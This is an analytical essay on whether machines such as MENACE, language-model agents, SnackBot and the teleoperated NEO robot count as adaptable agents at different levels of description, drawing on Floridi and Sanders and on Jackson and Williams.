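The mathematics behind this comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Write λ(*h*) for the probabilities with which an agent chooses its next action after history *h*, and σ(*h*) for the behaviour that the learning rule σ then selects from the basis. The basis generates the agent if

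λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

for every history that can occur. In other words, the agent always acts as the selected behaviour would. Theorem 3.1 is that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. One can therefore describe every agent as if it were searching through other behaviours, and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* takes this search to be the behavioural signature of learning.

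A machine that puts cups on the left and plates on the right can be described in two ways. If the basis contains two behaviours, "put everything on the left" and "put everything on the right", the machine switches behaviour whenever a plate follows a cup, although nobody would ordinarily say that it learns. If the basis contains the machine's own way of sorting, the machine never needs to switch. Theorem 3.1 supplies only the first description. The second follows from the definitions, since an agent that is already in the basis can always keep to a single behaviour from the basis.

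If the choice of basis determines the verdict, the verdict may seem uninformative. The 2023 paper gives two replies. The first is a conjecture that any definition of learning will need an arbitrarily chosen reference object. The second is that designers have few sensible choices in practice. For a neural network, the obvious basis is every possible setting of its weights. The hardware limits the number of weights, and the learning rule has to be efficient enough to run. The second reply is stronger, but it works best for artefacts, because the lodger's brain had no designer whose choice of basis we could use.

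*Adaptive Control Theory* offers a reply that also applies to people. Once engineers have agreed on what counts as a policy and a task, they can test whether a system adapts. The article compares a human operator with a simple servo, a device that uses feedback to follow a signal. Even the servo is adaptive if the basic policies are fixed output voltages, because it selects a new voltage from moment to moment. But if an engineer reverses the sign of the input, the servo's corrections push it away from the target and it oscillates, while a human operator reverses the response in less than half a second.

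A physical description under fixed laws would cover both the servo and the operator, and by the reasoning about F, neither would be adaptable. That conclusion would leave out the difference the engineer has just observed between them. The lodger and the robot are both adaptable with respect to how they put mugs away, but not with respect to F. This is not a defect in either of them, because nothing could be adaptable with respect to a rule that already includes everything it learns.

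### Switching the learning off

A possible repair is to compare a learner with a copy that cannot learn. Two copies of MENACE start with the same beads, including four of each colour in the opening box. One operator follows the manual. The other shakes the boxes and plays the moves in the same way, but always puts the beads back unchanged. If both copies then lose three games that began in a corner, the first copy's opening box will hold nine beads, only one of them white, so it will open in a corner 11% of the time. The second copy's box will still hold four white beads out of 12, so it will open there 33% of the time.

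More generally, let θ₀ be the parameters at the moment someone freezes the copy, and let θ*ₕ* be the parameters the other machine would have after a further history *h*. The machine is adaptable with respect to θ if, for some situation *s*, some action *a* and some possible history *h*,

chance of *a* in *s* with θ*ₕ* ≠ chance of *a* in *s* with θ₀.

Someone who has read the manual and counted every bead will get the same answer as someone who has only watched the games. Removing the updates would change how the machine played whether or not an observer knows F, and the first observer can calculate that difference in advance.

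*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar experiment, although its purpose was to illustrate a definition. Two programs moved around a grid that had ten versions, with different walls and rewards. At every step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the version would switch, and the programs could not see which one was active. Both used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. One program always moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result. In the other, this fraction shrank to zero, so the program gradually stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the program that kept learning collected more reward on average, and the researchers' full knowledge of both algorithms did not remove that difference.

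The comparison also applies equally to people and machines. If a drug blocked every lasting change in the lodger's brain from Monday on but left everything else working, she would still put mugs over the sink on Thursday. Without the drug, she puts them by the kettle. Even a neuroscientist who knew every law governing her brain would have to agree that the two cases differ.

Somebody still has to decide what to freeze. Freezing a thermostat's temperature reading would change its behaviour, but only because it could no longer respond to the present temperature. The test should therefore require that the frozen copy still respond normally to whatever is in front of it. Even with this requirement, the test is too easy to pass. A lamp with a push button hardly learns, but it passes because earlier presses determine whether the next one turns it on or off.

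Adding a standard of success helps. *Adaptive Control Theory* suggests calling a controller "really adaptive" to a task if it does not always succeed at first but eventually does with enough repetition. The lamp fails if the task is to be on after each press, because it keeps alternating between on and off. But a shoe that takes the shape of a foot passes, and the article describes this as the weakest kind of change that should count as adaptation. For a more demanding kind, a system that has adapted to one task must still be able to adapt to the other tasks.

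MENACE may fail this stronger requirement, because it cannot relearn a move whose beads have run out, even if a new opponent makes that move the best one. The mug robot does better, because if the owner changes their mind after Thursday, one correction reverses the two scores and the robot goes back to the sink.

The article also mentions a test for learning that Martens proposed in 1959. To pass, a system must adapt to each of two tasks that no single policy could satisfy together. Putting a mug over the sink and putting it by the kettle are two such tasks, so a robot that does each in turn, as its owner's wishes change, must have changed how it places mugs. The lodger would presumably pass the test too.

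These tests still depend partly on an observer. *Adaptive Control Theory* treats adaptation as a relation between a controller, the thing it controls and a purpose that a designer or observer assigns. Someone has to specify the task and the parts to freeze. After that, the result depends on the system and does not change when the observer learns more about its code. In Floridi and Sanders's version, by contrast, a machine can lose its adaptability when the observer counts the beads.

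Whether the machine is an agent is a separate question. The shoe example shows that adaptability is not enough for agency, which Floridi and Sanders would accept, since they also require interactivity and autonomy. It is less clear that adaptability is necessary. Suppose the lodger takes the drug on Thursday evening, after she has learned about the mugs. From then on she fails every test of adaptability. But on Friday she still gets up, makes tea, argues with the owner and puts her mug by the kettle, and most people would call her an agent.

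## Do today's AI agents adapt, and at which level?

Most AI agents in use today are rather like the lodger after she takes the drug. They run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict how a text continues, and the networks' weights usually stop changing when training ends. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating weights continually, and describes a model with frozen weights as unable to learn from its own experience in use. Yet people routinely correct these agents, often successfully.

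Suppose a language model now controls the mug robot. It receives a text description of what the camera records and what the owner says, and it writes commands for the arm. A correction could affect later mugs in four ways. It could stay in the text the model is reading, the robot could save it as a note, a company could train the model further, or the robot could rewrite its own instructions. A user sees only what the robot does. An operator, who runs the robot, also sees its instructions, logs and saved files. A developer has the weights and the algorithms as well.

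| Route | What changes (state) | What stays fixed (rule) | User sees | Operator sees | Developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Text the model is reading | Weights and the program that runs them | Mugs go by the kettle until the conversation ends | A longer log | Same weights, new input |
| Written memory | Saved notes | Weights and the program that runs them | Mugs go by the kettle next week too | A new line in a file | Same weights, a note added to the input |
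| Further training | Weights | Training algorithm | Different habits after an update | A new model version | New weights and the data behind them |
| Self-editing | Instructions or code | Weights and whatever runs the code | New methods, perhaps faster learning | Edited files | Same weights, different instructions |

The table uses a developer's distinction between state and rule, but to the user, all four routes can look like a change in the rule for putting mugs away.

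### Corrections that last one conversation

Language models can pick up a new pattern from examples in their input while their weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, describes it as behavioural adaptation without parameter learning. At the developer's level, the probability of each possible next word is a fixed function of the context and the weights, and a correction in the input changes only the context.

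Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can also describe the same computation as a change of weights. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains attention layers, which combine the current piece of text with what came before. An ordinary layer then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the current piece of text alone, and *a*′ its output when the context is included. The network computes *Wa*′. It would get the same result without the context if its weights were *W* + Δ*W*, where

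Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ ÷ ‖*a*‖².

With single numbers in place of matrices, let *W* be 2, *a* be 3 and *a*′ be 4. The network computes 2 × 4 = 8. The formula gives Δ*W* = 2 × 1 × 3 ÷ 9 = ⅔, so the new weight is 2⅔, and 2⅔ × 3 is also 8. The owner's correction can therefore be described as a new input to the old rule or as a new rule applied to the old input, and the robot does the same thing either way. Only the first description matches what the computer does, because the computer never calculates Δ*W*.

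The equivalence is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. Δ*W* depends on the piece of text being processed. If the next piece had *a* = 5 and *a*′ = 5.5, Δ*W* would be 0.2, so no single new set of weights stores the information about mugs. The formula also holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which would learn nothing from text about where mugs go.

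A special case in the same paper comes closer to learning in the ordinary sense. The model sees pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*, in its context and has to predict *y* for a new *x*. In a simplified transformer with suitably chosen weights, the examples have exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, to reduce the squared error. This proves that a network can learn from its context in this way, but not that large language models do. The experiments in *Learning without training* also used simple linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to a more general form of the network's building block, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

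We can show that the robot adapts without settling these questions. Suppose we run two copies of it and wipe one copy's conversation after every mug. If only the copy that keeps its conversation starts using the cupboard by the kettle, the robot is adaptable with respect to its context, but not its weights.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) name this difference. A language model shows contextual adaptation, while a robotic gripper that updates its stored parameters after successful and failed grasps shows parametric adaptation. The gripper can partly compensate when one of its parts responds less well to commands. They reserve a third kind, reflective adaptation, for people, who can change how they learn, for example by switching from trial and error to reasoning from rules. A robot with a frozen language model and a self-adjusting hand would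 adapt in the first two ways. If the owner restarted the conversation, the robot would forget where the mugs go but keep the adjustments it had made for holding them.

### Notes that last until next week

If the robot writes "mugs go by the kettle" in a file and adds the file to the model's context each morning, the correction outlasts the conversation. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this kind of external memory in an agent with frozen weights. The agent learned from verdicts on its results and from later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a static collection. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The agent solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks (26%).

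This resembles the earlier comparison between a learner and a copy that cannot learn. The weights were frozen throughout, so the improvement came from what had accumulated in memory, and a developer who looked only at the weights would not have seen it.

The note also fits Floridi and Sanders's remark about stored rules better than MENACE's beads do, because it is a rule written in English that the operator can read. The operator knows more about the robot than the owner does and can still say that its rule for mugs has changed. The operator can check this by deleting the line and seeing whether the mugs go back over the sink.

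The note can change what the agent does, even though it has no effect until the model reads it and the model's way of reading notes has not changed. The same is true of a note that the owner leaves for the lodger. If she follows it, she has changed what she does with mugs, even if she reads English exactly as she did before.

### When the weights change

Further training is the clearest change to the network among the four cases, because it changes the weights themselves. But it is often the weakest case of adaptability, because Floridi and Sanders also require that the system's own interactions bring about the change. Suppose a company collects conversations from thousands of homes, selects some of them, trains a new version of the model on them and sends it to every robot. A robot that nobody has ever corrected may then start putting mugs by the kettle, even though none of its own interactions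 changed its rule.

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what the system includes. MENACE's operator also changes the machine from outside, but only by following the manual, so it is natural to count the operator's work as part of the machine. The company's engineers, by contrast, decide which conversations to use and when to stop. A system that includes them adapts, but it is no longer just a robot. Without them, the robot has not adapted, because the change is like having a part replaced. This problem doesn't arise for the gripper, because its own successes and failures change its parameters.

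A user who notices new habits in an agent may be unable to tell whether they come from a saved note or an overnight update. An operator can find out by checking the files and the version number, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

For each task, the agent in *Memento-Skills* retrieves a relevant skill from its library, carries it out with the frozen model, and uses the feedback to revise the library. This changes the instructions the agent will follow next time, as in the version of MENACE with a newly printed manual after every game.

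An agent could go further and edit its instructions for learning. Suppose the original mug robot rewrote its second instruction so that each correction moved two points instead of one. Starting again from five points for the sink and none for the kettle, it would need two corrections instead of three to put the kettle ahead, with four points to the sink's one. In the notation used for MENACE, U would have changed as well as θ.

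A developer can still count the edited instructions as part of the state, but the fixed rule is then something like "run whatever the files contain". That rule describes the robot correctly but explains almost nothing about what it does with mugs. MENACE's fixed rule, by contrast, explained how wins and defeats changed its moves. The more of itself an agent can edit, the less its fixed rule explains about its behaviour. The frozen model's weights still matter because they limit which edits the agent is likely to make, but nobody can work out those limits by reading the weights, as one can learn MENACE's rule by reading its manual.

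### Does it matter that nobody understands the network?

In 2021, before most people had used a language model, Jackson and Williams called deep neural networks opaque rather than adaptable at the developer's level. They were right to separate opacity from adaptability. A network with fixed weights that sorts photographs of mugs from photographs of plates may baffle its developers, but it learns nothing from its work. MENACE does learn, even though anyone can inspect its state by counting its beads.

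This shows that opacity isn't evidence of adaptability, but it doesn't show that networks fail to adapt. To argue that, Jackson and Williams rely on their point that a robot's code has fixed rules, which fits in-context learning only loosely. Programmers write the code that runs the network and the algorithm that trains it, but they don't write a rule for how a remark about mugs should affect the next mug. The model learns whatever rule it follows during training. Dherin and colleagues could inspect every weight in the networks they experimented on, but still call the mechanisms of in-context learning "largely unknown".

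Developers can find out what a network will do with any particular input by running it, but they generally cannot say how it will behave across all the inputs it might receive. A list of MENACE's 287 boxes and their beads covers every position it can face. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs that are 100 pieces long. Nobody can check them all, so a general prediction would need a shorter account of what the weights do. The formula for Δ*W* does not provide such an account, because developers have to process the context to find *a*′ before they can calculate Δ*W*.

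According to Jackson and Williams, describing a robot at the developer's level requires knowing, among other things, the mechanisms by which it perceives the world, represents knowledge and selects actions. For a neural network, this could mean knowing the weights and the arithmetic performed on them, which developers do, or being able to explain what the network has learned and when a correction will change its behaviour, which they mostly can't.

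Floridi and Sanders's argument needs only the weights, the arithmetic, a record of the context and any saved files. A developer who has all of these could correctly say that the robot is not adaptable at this level without knowing whether a third correction will get it to move the mug. If the developer's level required the fuller account, nobody could yet describe a large language model at that level, so Jackson and Williams could not use it to reach a verdict on one.

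They should therefore choose the first reading, but it makes the developer's level less authoritative than its name suggests, because it is the view of someone who has all the numbers but not an understanding of how the robot works. At this level, all four routes count as "not adaptable", which doesn't help the people who build these systems. An engineer deciding whether to give a robot a memory, for example, needs to know which parts of the robot can change with experience.

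### Adding goals to the three criteria

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, keep Floridi and Sanders's three criteria and add normativity, the condition that goals or objectives guide the system's behaviour. They take this condition from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account of minimal agency. Their typology rates AI systems on eight dimensions, each with four grades from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (speculative general intelligence).

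Self-improvement is the dimension closest to adaptability. A static system never changes after release. A reactive one makes minor adjustments in response to immediate feedback, and an adaptive one improves through experience without outside retraining. An evolutionary system may rewrite its own procedures or produce new models. Wissuchek and Zschech classed evolutionary systems as speculative, but by March 2026 the agent in *Memento-Skills* was rewriting its stored skills, a modest form of evolutionary self-improvement.

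Grades are more informative than a yes or no, but they still depend on how long one observes the agent. In February 2025, Wissuchek and Zschech rated two OpenAI products. They graded Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, as reactive, and Operator, which used websites on a person's behalf, as adaptive. Yet both products responded to guidance within a session, carried nothing over to the next, and relied on developers to update the model. "Adaptive" fairly describes Operator within one session, but over a month of sessions it would have started from the same point each time.

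Normativity could supply a standard that adaptability lacks for telling improvement from mere change. The shoe that takes the shape of a foot, for example, changes without having a goal. Accounts differ on whose goals count. Wissuchek and Zschech accept goals that users set, so the mug robot qualifies. Miehling and colleagues use "normativity" for generating one's own goals, as distinct from finding the means to a given goal. The robot fails this stricter test because its owner decides where mugs belong. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are language automata, not autonomous agents. Barandiaran also helped devise the account from which Wissuchek and Zschech took the normativity condition.

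Their typology also blurs the condition of normativity by turning it into a dimension called "normative alignment", which measures how well a system handles rules and ethical norms. A system that pursues its functional goals without considering norms scores zero. But by their definition, any system guided by goals meets the condition, so a chess program guided only by the goal of winning would meet it and still score zero on the dimension meant to represent it.

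### Agency without intelligence

Floridi considers these systems agents, but not intelligent ones. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that language models process text with extraordinary success but without any understanding. By 2025 he had proposed the term "Artificial Agency" for a kind of agency that, as Campedelli reports, differs from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intentionality. The Spanish edition of his 2025 book *La differenza fondamentale* is titled *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), "This is not intelligence". The abstract of Moritz College of Law's lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes AI's achievement as "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence".

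In a conversation published by Public Seminar (2025), Floridi explains the idea with a jigsaw puzzle of a million pieces on a transparent screen. A person on one side watches a machine assemble Raphael's *School of Athens* and assumes that it knows which pieces are sky and which are building. On the machine's side, all the pieces are white, and it only matches their shapes. Floridi also compares AI to a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell from them whether a person or a machine did the washing.

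Adaptability does not require understanding, since MENACE learns noughts and crosses without any. But the dishwasher raises a problem for judging adaptability at the user's level. If we can't tell from clean dishes how they were washed, we can't tell from a mug by the kettle how the robot came to put it there. Floridi could reply that at the user's level, the robot's "rule" is the pattern in what it does, and this pattern has changed. The reply works, but someone could defend the robot's understanding in the same way. If it answers every question about mugs correctly, one might say that it understands mugs at the user's level.

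Floridi rejects this and calls the appearance of understanding an illusion that arises at the interface. He judges agency by what a system does but intelligence by how it does it. This is reasonable, since people often care how an answer was produced. But it fits poorly with his view that neither agency nor intelligence has a dominant level of description, and in the same conversation he says he has counted more than twenty kinds of intelligence. By his own method, "AI is not intelligent" is as incomplete as "this robot is an agent" until he specifies the level.

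## What separates actual from perceived agency in a robot?

Robotics researchers, too, often call a machine an agent without stating the level of description, leaving it unclear whether they mean how it appears to the people who meet it or how it works inside. Jackson and Williams wrote their theory to clear up this confusion in human-robot interaction research. They propose that a robot's perceived agency is its agency at the user's level of description, and its actual agency is its agency at the developer's level.

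### One term for many machines

Jackson and Williams found the terms "social agent" and "social agency" in at least 45 papers from a single conference series between 2011 and 2020, often without a definition. Researchers called robots social agents whether or not the robots had bodies, could use language or were autonomous. One team defined social agency circularly, as the degree to which people perceive a "social agent" as capable of humanlike social behaviour. The team measured it by asking people how "real" and how much "like a living creature" the robot seemed. Other teams measured it by trustworthiness or by where people looked. One theorist thought people can make temporary social agents out of dolls, axes and houses.

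Jackson and Williams define a social agent as an agent that can take social action, at whatever level of description is being used. They take their criteria for agency from Floridi and Sanders, who require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A social action is one that affects a person's "face", or public self-image, which includes the wish to be approved of and the wish to be left alone. Complimenting someone's choice of snack supports their face, while asking them to get out of the way threatens it. If a machine is interactive and can take social actions but isn't autonomous or isn't adaptable, Jackson and Williams suggest calling it a "social actor". They exclude dolls and axes from both categories because these do nothing in response to people.

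The user's level covers a robot's behaviour, appearance and voice. The developer's level adds the algorithms. The architecture level is between them and shows which programs, computers and people control the robot, but not how each works inside. Jackson and Williams compare these levels with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances", but chose the levels because real people tend to have these sets of information. They expect the architecture level to suit robot owners and volunteers who have just learned how an experiment worked.

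### SnackBot at three levels

The main example is SnackBot, a wheeled robot about 1.4 metres tall that delivered snacks in a university building. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which it served 21 employees and students for two months each. Participants ordered snacks on a website, and the robot brought each order to their office and chatted with them for about a minute.

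SnackBot drove itself along the corridors and avoided obstacles, but a hidden operator did much of the rest. The operator copied the office numbers from the orders, took over the steering when the robot got stuck, and moved its head and mouth. The operator also chose what SnackBot said, by loading a script and clicking on the next line after each reply. To keep the visits consistent, the team did not let operators make up lines. If no line fitted, SnackBot said "I have no idea" or laughed. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) describes it as human operators doing technical work that the researchers present to participants as a machine's.

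Jackson and Williams call SnackBot a social agent at the user's level. It clearly seemed interactive and autonomous, since it turned up, started conversations and responded to answers, but they do not say what made it adaptable. The best evidence is that, after four deliveries, SnackBot began to refer to the past with half of the participants, for example by mentioning how often they had ordered the same snack. The other half heard new remarks about the weather or baseball, which do not suggest that their actions had changed the robot. Jackson and Williams accept that some robots do not count as agents at the user's level because nothing in their behaviour looks like learning, and SnackBot may have been such a robot for this half of its customers.

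They hold that the robot is not an agent at the developer's level, but that the whole system might be one because it includes a human being.

The robot is also not an agent at the architecture level, because a machine that someone controls remotely is not an agent "in and of itself". Jackson and Williams do not say which criterion it fails. SnackBot's conversation probably fails on autonomy, because once the description includes the operator's clicks, each line is a direct response to a click. The robot found its own way between offices, so its driving was autonomous, but nothing in the study suggests that experience changed how it drove. It therefore seems right that the robot is not an agent, but for different reasons in its conversation and its driving.

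### Replacing the operator with software

Suppose a program now selects the robot's lines instead of an operator. This would have been quite easy to arrange, because Lee and colleagues wrote the scripts so that basic speech recognition could have run them. They used an operator so that participants would not have to wear headsets. The team had already tested a prototype that offered free snacks to passers-by, using five phrases triggered by a person. Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues concluded in *The Snackbot* (2009) that software might be able to handle the whole conversation, because people's exchanges with the robot soon fell into a stable pattern.

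If the program chose the same lines at the same moments as the operator, nothing would change at the user's level. The verdict on the robot would not change at the developer's level either, for the same reason as with other learning machines. But Jackson and Williams admit that this SnackBot seems more of an agent than the one with an operator, and they introduce the architecture level to explain the difference. At that level, a robot that does its own computing might be an agent, while a robot under the remote control of "either a person or another machine" is not.

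The words "another machine" are a problem because they could make agency depend on where the computer is. The operator's laptop communicated with SnackBot over a wireless network. If the new program ran on that laptop in another room, SnackBot would not be an agent at the architecture level. If someone then strapped the laptop to the robot's base, SnackBot might become an agent, although the program and everything the robot said and did would be the same. By this standard, a robot whose language model runs in a data centre is not an agent either, however much it learns.

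Jackson and Williams could reply that the agent is the robot and the laptop together, wherever the laptop is. They already allow something similar when they say that SnackBot and its operator might jointly count as an agent. The reply is sensible, but it means we cannot judge agency at the architecture level until we have decided where the robot ends. For most purposes, it seems better to draw the boundary around whatever makes the choices than around the plastic shell. Moving the laptop then makes no difference, but replacing the operator with software does, because the larger system no longer contains a person.

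### Two meanings of "perceived"

The proposal about "perceived" and "actual" agency is partly about how to read other people's papers. Jackson and Williams put "actual" in quotation marks and say that researchers in their field mostly care about how people perceive a robot. The proposal also explains why many researchers called robots they had built social agents, even though they knew that the robots had no goals or intentions, or that a colleague was controlling them. If these researchers were speaking at the user's level of description, they could use the term without being confused about how their robots worked.

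The term "perceived moral agency" comes from Jaime Banks, a communication researcher who published a questionnaire for measuring it in 2019. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) reproduces the definition, which concerns people's attribution of agency or morality to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". Banks's later paper, *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, explains moral agency as the capacities to be and do good or bad. A researcher can therefore measure what people believe or assume about a robot's moral agency without knowing whether they are right.

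Jackson and Williams argue that their two levels explain why the concept of perceived agency is useful. But agency at the user's level depends on what the robot observably does, not on whether a user attributes agency to it. People who see the same behaviour have the same evidence about agency at that level, yet they can differ in what they attribute to the robot. When SnackBot asked one study participant about a tour of the building, he or she told it that somebody would probably program the answer. An office-mate who overheard said, perhaps jokingly, that this had made SnackBot feel bad, and the participant apologised to the robot on its next visit. Another participant called it "an ATM that dispenses snacks". A questionnaire like Banks's is meant to measure such differences, which are lost if we only classify the robot as an agent at the user's level.

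Jackson and Williams's own theory also needs the distinction between actual and perceived agency. A child who says that a doll is hungry attributes something like agency to it, yet Jackson and Williams say that dolls cannot be social agents. They say their account gives people a role "without reducing social agency to the mere ascription thereof". If so, "perceived agency" is a misleading name for agency at the user's level.

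They are more persuasive when they object that some questions in Banks's questionnaire confuse being morally good with being a moral agent, and that the questionnaire does not measure whether a machine can take moral action. One might add that its "dependency" dimension combines reliance on programming with reliance on other human control. A participant who thought SnackBot followed a script and one who suspected a hidden operator could both rate it as highly dependent, though only the second would think a person was choosing its lines.

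In 2021, Jackson and Williams thought that the term "perceived moral agency" had not caught on. Researchers have since adopted it, roughly in Banks's sense. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, for example, treats perceived agency as the extent to which people view an AI system as capable of autonomous, intentional and goal-directed action. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* warns of an "asymmetry between user perception and technical reality". If perceived agency were simply agency at another level of description, the user's perception and the technical description would both be correct, and there would be no reason for the warning.

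### Can a user be mistaken?

In the earlier case, a technician secretly steers the mug robot all week. The robot still counts as an agent at the user's level, and that description is correct. But the owner's belief that the robot chose Thursday's cupboard is false, because the technician chose it.

These three facts can vary separately, as a few versions of the same week show. The owner sees exactly the same behaviour in each.

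| Version of the week | Agent at the user's level? | What the owner believes | What chose the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that learns | Yes | The robot learned | The robot's scores |
| Secret technician | Yes | The robot learned | The technician |
| Robot that learns, with a suspicious owner | Yes | Someone is steering it | The robot's scores |
| Robot with a timer | No, though it looks like one | The robot learned | A timer set for Thursday |

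The suspicious owner attributes no agency to the robot. If perceived agency meant agency at the user's level of description, the robot would have perceived agency even though the only person watching it perceives none.

Jackson and Williams have a good reply about the technician, which is that the owner who assumes nobody is steering has gone beyond the user's level and made a claim at the architecture level. That level has an observable for who controls the robot, and the owner has given it the wrong value. So the method of levels allows for this kind of mistake, as long as we identify the level at which the person made it. But then the user's level describes only the information people have, not what they conclude from it, and people usually do draw conclusions. When Lee and colleagues asked SnackBot's customers how it worked, the customers wondered how much it did by itself, but none believed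 they were communicating with an operator through it.

The robot with the timer is different because its owner is wrong at the user's own level. This robot would have switched to the kettle cupboard on Thursday even if nobody had corrected it, so it did not adapt. The corrections and the cupboards are both observables for the owner, who could discover the mistake without reading any code by leaving the mugs alone for a week. Jackson and Williams make a similar point about interactivity. An observer who concludes that a robot responds to a stimulus must infer that the response would not have occurred without it, and that inference can be wrong.

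Some of SnackBot's customers made mistakes that further observation could correct. Several decided that it had a crush on one participant, because it visited her first and seemed to talk to her longer than to anyone else. But the order of visits was mechanical, and the recordings showed that it said as much to others. Another participant thought SnackBot could recognise people until she saw it ask a closed door, "May I pass?"

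The developer's level is therefore a poor place to look for actual agency in the ordinary sense. By Jackson and Williams's standard, none of the robots in the table is an agent at that level, so we cannot use that verdict to tell which owners are mistaken. A developer who read the code and found the timer would be relying on a difference between learning and a timer that the verdict "not adaptable" does not reflect. At the architecture level, we can tell whether a technician is in control, but we cannot see the timer, because it is inside the robot. To find out whether the first owner is right, we need to know whether the corrections changed the robot's behaviour and whether the robot or somebody else made the choice.

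Being fooled by secret remote control is also a different mistake from seeing an agent where there is none. Somebody does learn where the mugs go, and the owner is wrong only about who. The same thing can happen between people. Corti, in *Developing the cyranoid method*, revives a technique of the psychologist Stanley Milgram in which one person repeats, in real time, words that a hidden person transmits to an earpiece. Listeners who do not know about the arrangement correctly take the speaker to be an agent, since the speaker is a person, but mistakenly believe that the speaker is choosing the words.

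SnackBot's customers made a weaker version of this mistake. The operator only selected lines that the research team had written in advance, so the customers weren't chatting freely with a hidden person either. Jackson and Williams note that a robot with an operator may be more likely to count as an agent at the user's level than one running its own simple software. On their definition, hiding a person behind a robot can raise its perceived agency. That is plausible as a prediction of what people will believe, but it is a good reason not to treat perceived agency as a fact about the robot.

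### What the owners of a home robot know

Remote operators have since moved from research projects into products. The company 1X offers NEO, a humanoid robot for housework, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Fortune (2025) reported that in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test, NEO did none of the tasks autonomously. For a complicated job such as cleaning a bathroom, an owner would have to let a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset control the robot and use its cameras. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators steering it at first. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a headset.

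1X tells buyers about the teleoperation. According to Engadget's *1X Neo is a $20,000 home robot that will learn chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that teleoperators would do much of the work at first. Owners choose the task and the time in an app, and an operator cannot take control without their approval. Owners can also bar the operator from parts of the home, and the company can blur people in the operator's view. This makes NEO very different from SnackBot. An owner who has booked an operator to fold the laundry knows that the operator is doing the folding, and so describes the robot at the architecture level, as Jackson and Williams expected owners to do.

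The company's sales language is less clear. 1X's order page promises "basic autonomy" on arrival and offers an "Expert" who can "remotely supervise" the robot during complex tasks. The launch announcement has the Expert "guide" NEO through chores it does not know. These words suggest that the robot does the chore while a person helps. If the person is moving the robot's arms from a headset, it would be more accurate to say that the person does the chore through the robot. A buyer can therefore know that an operator is involved but underestimate how much the operator does.

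1X also says that these sessions help NEO to learn. If an operator folds shirts through the robot this month and NEO folds them by itself next month, the owner will be right to say that it has learned, provided the sessions caused the change. So an owner may need to ask whether NEO does each chore by itself, and ask again after an update. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports a similar practice at the Chinese company Unitree, which has told customers that most tasks will require teleoperation to train their robots.

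A guest who watches NEO fold a shirt has not seen the app or approved the operator. The Robot Report, a trade publication, argued that 1X would need to be upfront about when somebody is controlling its robots remotely. NEO signals this with lights on its ears, which change colour during a remote session. Anyone in the room who knows what the colours mean can tell whether an operator is in control, which makes this an observable at the user's level. A guest who does not know what they mean could still mistake the operator's work for NEO's own.

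Most people still see robots like NEO only in videos. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026) checked ten videos by robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, and one had a partial label. Five had no statement about autonomy, and the site could not check 1X's video because it had no captions. Floridi judged his rock, pendulum and Alice by what a camera would record in 30 seconds. Such a recording may be enough to decide whether a robot is an agent at the level of the video, but it cannot show whether someone in a headset is controlling the robot.

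## What makes people see an agent, and does knowing the mechanism stop them?

Two guests who watch NEO fold a shirt can disagree about whether the robot means to fold it, because some people see agents more readily than others. Researchers have measured these impressions with questionnaires, judgements of timing and recordings of brain activity. It is hard to tell whether technical knowledge removes the impression, partly because researchers use "perceived agency" to mean several different things.

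### What the questionnaires ask

The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) reproduces a questionnaire that Trafton and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants judge 13 statements about an entity, including that it acts with purpose, has goals, can create new goals and wanted to perform its actions. Trafton and colleagues hold that people perceive agency in something when they would attribute its actions mainly to its own thoughts and feelings and less to its surroundings.

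This requires more than Floridi and Sanders do, since they leave out thoughts and feelings. An adaptable robot can also score low. The mug robot changed cupboards because its owner corrected it, and an owner who focuses on this might say that the surroundings drove the robot, even though responding to the corrections is what made it adaptable. A low score on this scale therefore doesn't show that someone thinks a robot cannot learn.

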